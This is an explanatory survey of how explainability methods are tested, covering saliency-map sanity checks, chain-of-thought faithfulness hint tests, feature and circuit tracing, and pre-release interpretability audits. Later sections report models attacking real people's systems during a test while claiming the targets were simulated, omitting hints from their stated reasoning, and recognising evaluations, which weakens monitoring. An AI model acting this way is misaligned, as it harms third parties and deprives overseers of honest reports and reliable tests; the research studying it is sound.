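Human judgement is a poor substitute for a known correct explanation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears in the training photographs only in front of trees. A heat map that marks the trees may accurately describe a model that learned to recognise them, even though it looks wrong to a person. An explanation also isn't shown to be correct just because it reproduces the model's outputs. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) observe in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable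 AI Methods* that explanations that do this about equally well can still conflict.

Researchers have therefore invented many partial measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, groups them into 41 metrics and finds that few have a threshold for what counts as a good explanation. Some are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the shares add up to the output's difference from the baseline. Shapley values and integrated gradients pass it by construction. The more informative tests change something whose effect the tester can predict, such as the model's weights or its training data. They don't measure whether a correct explanation helps anyone, which *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats as a separate question.

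### Randomising the weights

A heat map that describes what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they made new heat maps of the same pictures and measured how similar these were to the original maps. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

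Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, the combined method that brought out the tiger cat's stripes, did the same, so the most convincing pictures barely depended on the trained weights.

The signs of the shares from integrated gradients became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many more layers had been randomized. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the photograph's shapes appear in the heat map. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

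A tool that fails this test is a poor choice for finding faults in a model. Passing is much weaker evidence in a tool's favor, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe how the network uses them. Researchers have also designed tools with the test in mind, such as the one in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019).

A tool may fail a test partly because of the images used, since a map of a photograph with only one object has little else to outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed this version of the test. The paper still accepts the principle that an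 explanation should depend on the model.

Researchers still use the test, and recent tools vary widely in how they perform on it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a heat-map tool called SEAMS and reports that, after randomising all the weights, the old and new maps of 100 photographs had a correlation of only 0.28, and the regions they marked overlapped by about 4 percent. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) finds a correlation of about 1.00 for SplitLRP, one of the tools it examines, after randomising a network's last three layers. Integrated gradients did well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applied the test to a weather-forecasting network, so a tool's mixed result on photographs may not carry over to other data.

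*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that recognises crop diseases. Randomising only the final classifier reduced Grad-CAM's correlation with its original maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, the correlation was 0.75 and fell below 0.35 only after the randomisation reached earlier layers. SmoothGrad had been better at pointing to the diseased spots on the leaves, so a plant expert would probably have preferred its maps, even though they depended less on what the final classifier had learned.

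### Planting a known flaw

Researchers can test explanation tools on a model with a fault they chose, so that part of the correct explanation is known. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network sorted empty backgrounds with 97 percent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use them. The researchers ran 15 tools on it and compared the results with maps that gave weight only to the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, so all the tools detected the fault.

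The same tools gave little sign of a different fault, wrong labels in the training data. The researchers mislabelled 10 percent of the training images and trained a new network. Its maps for mislabelled images looked much like the maps from a network trained with the correct labels, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

Unlike the researchers in the background test, a developer checking a real model usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One of their networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and they added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images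 made it choose the linked class more than 85 percent of the time.

When the researchers gave the flawed network tagged X-rays, the heat maps marked the tag. Their similarity to a map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the tool. No tool reliably revealed that a network depended on the blur. The maps also failed to reveal the tag problem on ordinary X-rays, which have no tag to highlight. A developer who didn't suspect the tag might look only at those images.

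False alarms were also common. Maps for a network that ignored the tag still had similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 with the map of the tag alone. For plain gradients, the score was 0.65 when the network used the tag and 0.56 when it didn't, so it would do little to help a developer tell the two cases apart. Of the study's 200 participants, those who hadn't been warned about possible flaws did not conclusively reject the flawed models with any of the tools.

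These results support using the tools to confirm a visible flaw someone already suspects, but give little reason to rely on them to find an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare tools and concluded, more favourably, that some may detect flaws their users don't know about.

Artificial data can provide a fuller answer than a single planted flaw. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a collection of computer-drawn birds whose wings, beaks and other parts a researcher can remove cleanly, without leaving a hole in the picture. They define the importance of a part as

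importance = output with the part − output without it

They extended this method to black-and-white images, tables and time series, tested nine widely used tools, and found "significant limitations" in current techniques.

However, the definition is a choice. For the approved loan applicant, removing one fact at a time lowers the score by 50 for income, 30 for low debt and 10 for the job. The Shapley values are 40, 20 and 10. The order is the same, but the sizes differ because removing facts one at a time double-counts the 20 points for income and low debt together. A test that used the one-at-a-time figures as the right answer would penalise correctly calculated Shapley values.

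### Deleting the inputs ranked highest

Another test can be run without knowing the correct explanation. If a tool has found the pixels that matter most, deleting them should reduce the network's accuracy more than deleting other pixels. But the network was not trained on photographs with most of their pixels missing, so its accuracy may fall because the images are unfamiliar rather than because they lack information.

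Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this effect. Their network correctly classified 76.68 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information the network needed, and most of the drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

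ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Its developers applied it to 18 ways of estimating importance on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, and SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two SmoothGrad variants clearly beat random choice: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much the maps vary.

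Although retraining solves one problem, it produces a different network from the one the tool explained. Suppose two neighbouring pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. Deleting that pixel doesn't reduce the new network's accuracy, since it can learn to use the second. A perfectly faithful map would then score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a loss of information, and respond by deleting different amounts. But photographs are highly redundant, as their 63.53 percent result shows, so ROAR is better evidence about where an image holds information than about which pixels the original network used.

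Testers who don't retrain the model must choose what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of tools in deletion tests depends heavily on this choice, much as Shapley values depend on the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a given set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the developers must have trained the model on inputs with such changes. Gradients fail the first requirement because they measure only slight changes, and ordinary deletion methods fail the second. Developers who accept this definition must plan for explanation before training, so it offers little help with models already built.

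The measures also give conflicting results. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which ranked highest under ROAR, were in the planted-background test. When the researchers used a map that marked the whole background and nothing else, these two scored 0.06 and 0.08, while the other 13 tools scored between 0.44 and 0.70. When they used a map weighted by each tool's own response to the empty background, the same two scored highest. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanations of models that read documents, finds that two of its faithfulness measures do not correlate with any of the others.

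*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to three choices: what the explanation is supposed to claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. A bank's auditor would therefore have to decide first what the explanation claims. Changing only the applicant's debt and rerunning the model is enough to check that low debt would have raised the score to 90, but not that debt contributed −12.5 points relative to the average applicant.

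### Tools that disagree about the same case

Conflicting explanations also cause problems in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Almost all the time, 22 of them used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. They objected when the top inputs differed between tools, came in a different order or had opposite signs, but they expected different methods to produce different numbers and didn't mind that. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

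The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on the same cases. Their data included records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They measured, among other things, how many top inputs two tools had in common and how many of those held the same position in both rankings.

For a network that judged defendants from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked the facts in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the tools worked with patches of pixels or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which use patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which use single pixels,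 was 0.001.

Tools can disagree without any of them being broken, as the refused loan applicant's case showed, but people may mistake their figures for answers to the same question. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 percent of the responses indicated that the practitioner either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as favouring one tool, or didn't know how to choose.

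*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different explanation tools agree more about it. Agreement makes explanations easier to use, but two tools can agree and both be wrong. A model's owner can also manipulate explanations so that they misrepresent the model, so independent testing is important whenever the owner has something to hide.

### Impossibility theorems

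Some limits would remain even if a tool worked exactly as designed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved one in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered a person who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model would respond if one input changed. For example, a refused applicant might wonder whether a higher income would help, or a doctor might wonder whether a model is using a mark on an X-ray.

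The theorem applies under three conditions. First, the tool's shares must add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each share must depend only on that input's own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both requirements. Second, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the person is asking about. Third, the model must belong to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way farther from it, such as neural networks of moderate size.

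An invented example with one input, income, shows why this is a problem. The baseline is an income of $20,000, and the applicant earns $40,000. In model 1, the score rises by 1 point per $1,000, while in model 2 it rises by 2 points per $1,000 up to $35,000 and then falls by 2 points per $1,000. Both models score the applicant 20 points above the baseline, so income's share is 20 in both. A raise would help the applicant under model 1 and hurt them under model 2, but the applicant cannot tell from the share which model the bank uses.

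Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for every case and every kind of local behaviour someone might want to tell apart. For any rule that decides from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls,

lowest accuracy on rising models + lowest accuracy on falling models ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1. A rule that is right at least 80 percent of the time for every rising model must be right at most 20 percent of the time for some falling models.

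This result concerns the worst case, and the tools might do better on real models. The researchers tested that possibility with neural networks trained on five tables and three image collections. They changed inputs by up to 10 percent of their range and compared the effects with what the attributions suggested. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no tool did well on images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar weakness for 116 features inside a language model. SHAP's estimates correlated at about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of each feature's effect, but not reliably with its direction.

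The theorem leaves a good deal possible. Shapley values still correctly divide the difference from a baseline, if that is what someone wants to know. For linear models, attributions do reveal how the output will respond. A gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, a tester can skip attribution and run the model on many altered copies of the case. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the chance of detecting that a model responds to an input is

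1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest response that matters, δ is the size of the change to the input, and n is the number of runs. If 2ε / Lδ is 0.1, for example, 22 runs give a 90 percent chance. The number grows quickly when several inputs may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking ten pixels of a watermark could take about 20,000 runs, which a company could afford but an applicant with limited access could not.

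In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them by overall importance can at once be faithful to the model, stable when a developer retrains it with different random numbers, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. This is because chance in training can produce one model that depends more on the first of two similar inputs and an equally good model that depends more on the second. A complete ranking that is faithful to each model has to change the order of the two inputs from one model to the other, so it isn't stable. The researchers also checked the proof by computer.

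They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are usually strongly correlated. When a lender retrains it, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half, so the main reason given to a refused applicant could depend on chance. For models built from successive decision trees, they derive that the input chosen first can receive up to

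1 / (1 − ρ²)

times the share of its near-twin, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.8 this is almost three times.

Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging the attributions, which reduces reversals to below 1 percent and reports similar inputs as tied. This suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs generally predict default. It is less suitable for a refused applicant, because the bank used one model and the average describes models that had no part in the decision. They stress that SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly.

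Giving credit to groups of inputs avoids some of these problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate shares for each input cannot properly describe even some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that shares for groups can. In the loan model, such an explanation could give 20 points to income and low debt together instead of splitting the points between them by convention.

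### Finding faults without a complete account

Defenders of explanation tools reply that a tool can help find faults even if it doesn't fully describe the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes this view, treating explanations as signals to use alongside other methods of debugging and validation. For example, LIME revealed that a classifier of religious posts relied on the word "Posting". Whether or not LIME's numbers were exact, the developers could test the classifier on other web pages and see it fail.

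A recent experiment on sound recordings supports the defenders. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a procedure that collects the moments an explanation tool marks as important and looks for sounds that recur in them. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned to rely on four. The procedure clearly identified three of these. The fourth was wind, which it reported as a continuous sound. It found no shortcuts in models that had learned none. The result is better than the X-ray study's, though five planted sounds are a small sample and real faults may be less distinct.

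The reply is strongest when someone can check what the tool suggests. A developer who sees a heat map highlight a hospital tag can remove the tag and run the model again, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. A missed fault is more serious because nothing prompts anyone to check, so heat maps that show no problem are poor evidence that a model is safe to deploy. An applicant who receives reasons for a refusal usually can't run the model to check them, so a tool that is good enough to give a developer leads may not be good enough to supply those reasons.

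## Tests of language models' stated reasoning and of their internals

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, each time calculating what is likely to come next. Anyone can ask it for its reasons and get an answer without a separate explanation tool. Many recent models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side, 13, and adds the three sides to get 30.

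A reader can check every line of this arithmetic, but correct arithmetic does not show that the model reached 30 this way. The same opaque network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers have tested whether such reasoning is faithful, and have also tried to trace the network's computation directly.

### The hint test

The most common test resembles the experiments that planted a flaw in an image network. A researcher asks a model a question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning says so. The score is

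faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, applies the test to moral judgements. It uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, but only those where the forum's users judged the poster to be in the wrong. One version of the prompt adds that an expert thinks the poster is not in the wrong. If the model then agrees with the expert but cites only details from the post, its reasoning has left out what changed the verdict.

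The same omission could mislead a loan applicant. Suppose a bank has a language model assess written applications, and one file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model refuses the loan and mentions only the applicant's debt in its reasoning. If the model would have granted the loan without the note, the applicant will spend their appeal arguing about the debt.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions. Barez and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and that the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

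Developers later trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before answering. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two of them in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In the same study, as Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me*, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign of openness. Young also notes that when further training made the models use hints more, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

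### Rates in 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

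These rates are higher than those of 2025, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young offers three explanations: the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed.

The method of scoring also makes a large difference. Young scored each case in two ways. In one, a single language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search counted any typical mention of the hint, and a panel of three language models judged the remaining cases. The two methods gave these rates, in percent:

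| Hint | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags around the question contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap for the professor suggests that the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion but often did not present it as the reason for the answer. Someone trying to understand the decision needs to know whether the reasoning presented the opinion as the reason or only mentioned it.

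The final answer shown to a user may disclose even less than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time but in the final answer only about 28.6 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An applicant or patient who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements that a researcher can find in the full reasoning.

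Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several signs of it, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others in the paper's tests, but not entirely faithful. Barez and colleagues cite another example, in which a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in the next step without comment. Its final answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps.

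### When an omission matters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A chain of thought, like any readable account of a large network, has to leave things out. The hint test classified at least 80 percent of the reasoning from three small models as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced this reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one it changed in 60 percent. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint can therefore still help produce the answer.

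They also generated many chains of thought for each question. With a hint from a professor, one model had a chance of nearly 90 percent of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as evidence that a single chain of thought often leaves out the hint merely because it is selective. But if each attempt has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is

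1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A person who reads one explanation would have only a 13 percent chance of learning about the hint. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual marks, and Zaman and Srivastava accept this as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

Barez and colleagues also allow a chain of thought to leave things out. They require that changing a step can change the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on the reasoning, and that the reasoning discloses every critical cause and follows sound standards such as logic. A hint that reversed the answer is a critical cause. Whether leaving it out makes the reasoning unfaithful or incomplete is partly a matter of definition, but a refused applicant who wants to contest the decision loses the same information either way.

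Researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's written reasoning misrepresents its computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7 percent depended on the written reasoning being a true account of that computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

An incomplete chain of thought can still help people catch harmful behaviour. A monitor, usually another language model, reads an AI agent's reasoning and actions and tries to stop the agent before it does damage. For this purpose, the reasoning only has to contain a warning sign when the agent is about to do something wrong. A reasoning trace could pass this test and fail the hint test, which is why *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the two as separate questions. Monitoring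 may also be getting harder. In pre-release tests for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### How researchers extract features

A researcher with access to a model's weights can look at its computation directly. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents many more concepts than it has activations and spreads each concept over many of them.

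Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If h is the list, dᵢ a pattern and aᵢ the strength of that pattern, the training minimises

|h − Σ aᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The squared term measures how badly the patterns reproduce the list, and the λ term penalises using many patterns. Researchers call these patterns features. They then look at the texts in which a feature is strong and give it a label, such as "Texas".

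To see what the penalty does, suppose the list is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can use 3 of the first pattern and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or 5 of the last pattern alone, for a penalty of 5λ. Both reproduce the list exactly, so training favours the single pattern because its penalty is lower. This preference comes from the autoencoder, and the network may not divide its concepts in the same way. The labels are also interpretations, since a person or another model has to decide what the texts have in common.

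A newer method produces sentences instead of labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry information about the activation. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

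### How researchers trace a circuit

A list of features shows what a model represents but not how it gets from one step to the next. To find the steps, researchers choose one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They draw the strongest connections as a graph, and a connected path through it is called a circuit. To test the circuit, they strengthen or suppress a feature and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts.

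Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found features representing that Dallas is in Texas, which led to features representing that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than a convincing heat map, because the researchers changed an intermediate step and got the result they would expect if the model used that step.

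Tracing can also show that a model's description of its own reasoning is false. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written texts but had to develop its own way of doing it.

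In another case, the researchers gave Claude a hard problem and a wrong hint about the answer. The written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, but the features showed that Claude had worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that would lead to it. With the hint test, researchers can only infer such a process from the change in the answer.

### What tracing leaves out

These examples cover very little of what a model does. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple prompts, and that some of what the method shows may come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, a person needed several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The accompanying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers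 tried. Those prompts were not a representative sample of what people ask, so the figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour tracing can explain.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to explain behaviour nobody planted. The study's program searches a model's responses for something unexpected, then edits the prompt and generates new responses to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma model gave the range of values returned by a short piece of code as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the program renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused the mistake.

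The researchers then gave another language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The model did no better with any of three activation-reading tools, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, than with the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments on models trained to hide a particular behaviour. The tools usually identified both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. Natural language autoencoders did so for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

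The study did not allow the tools to alter the model's activations, so it did not test the kind of intervention that changed Austin to Sacramento. Still, it shows that reading a model's internals is often a poor way to find out why it gave a particular answer. Editing the prompt and running the model again is more direct, and a complete investigation cost only one or two dollars.

### Internal evidence before release

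Developers have also used evidence from a model's internals to help decide whether the model is safe to release. They publish their test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside a network.

One of these tests examined whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it treated invented situations as tests. It had behaved better than earlier models in situations designed to tempt it into blackmail or sabotage. The researchers found features that were active in such artificial situations and suppressed those features. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, harmful behaviour then increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. The test could not prove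 that the model was safe, but it made the possibility that the model had recognised the tests less worrying.

Later audits looked for discrepancies between a model's internals and its written reasoning. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment during forbidden actions, even when the written reasoning showed none. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before making that model available in its own agentic tools. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internals represented some reckless actions as transgressive as it carried them out.

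This evidence can change how developers interpret a test result, but it has not become a requirement for models. The Sonnet 4.5 card bases the model's required level of protection on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and sets no minimum for how much of the model's computation researchers must understand.

### Models that recognise a test

Validation by behaviour relies on a model behaving in use as it did in testing, but a model that can tell the two apart may not. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and the problem has grown since. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reported that a pre-release version of a recent Anthropic model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests too,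 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A calculation shows how much this could weaken a test. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent cases, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3 percent of similar cases. Now suppose the model treats 960 of those cases as possible tests, and always behaves well when it does so. Only the other 40 cases are evidence of how it behaves otherwise, and from those the tester can rule out only a misbehavior rate above about 7 percent, at the same confidence. This is the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may behave no differently as a result.

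Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of test awareness as well as its frequency. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that internal evidence linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

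A model's behaviour and its stated reasons can both be hard to interpret, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. In its reasoning, the model often claimed on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

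Newer models did better in the same investigation, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated. Both predict good results in a test the model recognises, so those results alone cannot settle the disagreement.

For some uses, a tester can keep a model from telling a trial from actual use. A bank, for example, can run a language model on real loan applications as they arrive without showing its outputs to the loan officers. Developers can't do this for rare and dangerous situations, such as an opportunity to sabotage a power station, because they have to stage those situations. Internal evidence could add the most to behavioural tests in such cases.

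### Whether release should wait for understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgent work on interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that AI systems would soon be too powerful and too central to society for people not to understand how they work. He hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal, before a model's release, whether it tends to deceive or seek power, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He worried about deploying very capable systems without such a tool but did not propose halting releases until it existed. He called for more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to gain time.

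Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no such scan is likely to be reliable enough. Current tools leave part of a model's activations unexplained, so deception could be in the part they miss. Finding a suspicious feature is informative, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model is honest. He doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, since a capable deceptive model could pass them. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability, so that one may catch what another misses.

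In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work had produced few practical results, and that it may be impossible to compress the workings of an enormous network into an explanation a person can understand. In their view, large models are complex systems whose behaviour people cannot derive from the parts. They prefer to study and control broad patterns in a model's representations rather than trace individual mechanisms.

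The 2026 results support parts of both criticisms. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help predict the effect of ordinary prompt edits, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts. But internal evidence has revealed test awareness that a model's written reasoning did not mention, so the field has produced something useful for safety by answering narrow questions, without a full account of the network.

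A rule that no model may be released until people understand it would therefore block every large language model for the foreseeable future. A more practical rule would require developers, before release, to check the model's internals and investigate any conflict between the results and the model's behaviour or stated reasoning. It would also have to give independent testers access to those internals, because someone who can only submit prompts cannot repeat the checks.

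## Accuracy comparisons between readable and opaque models

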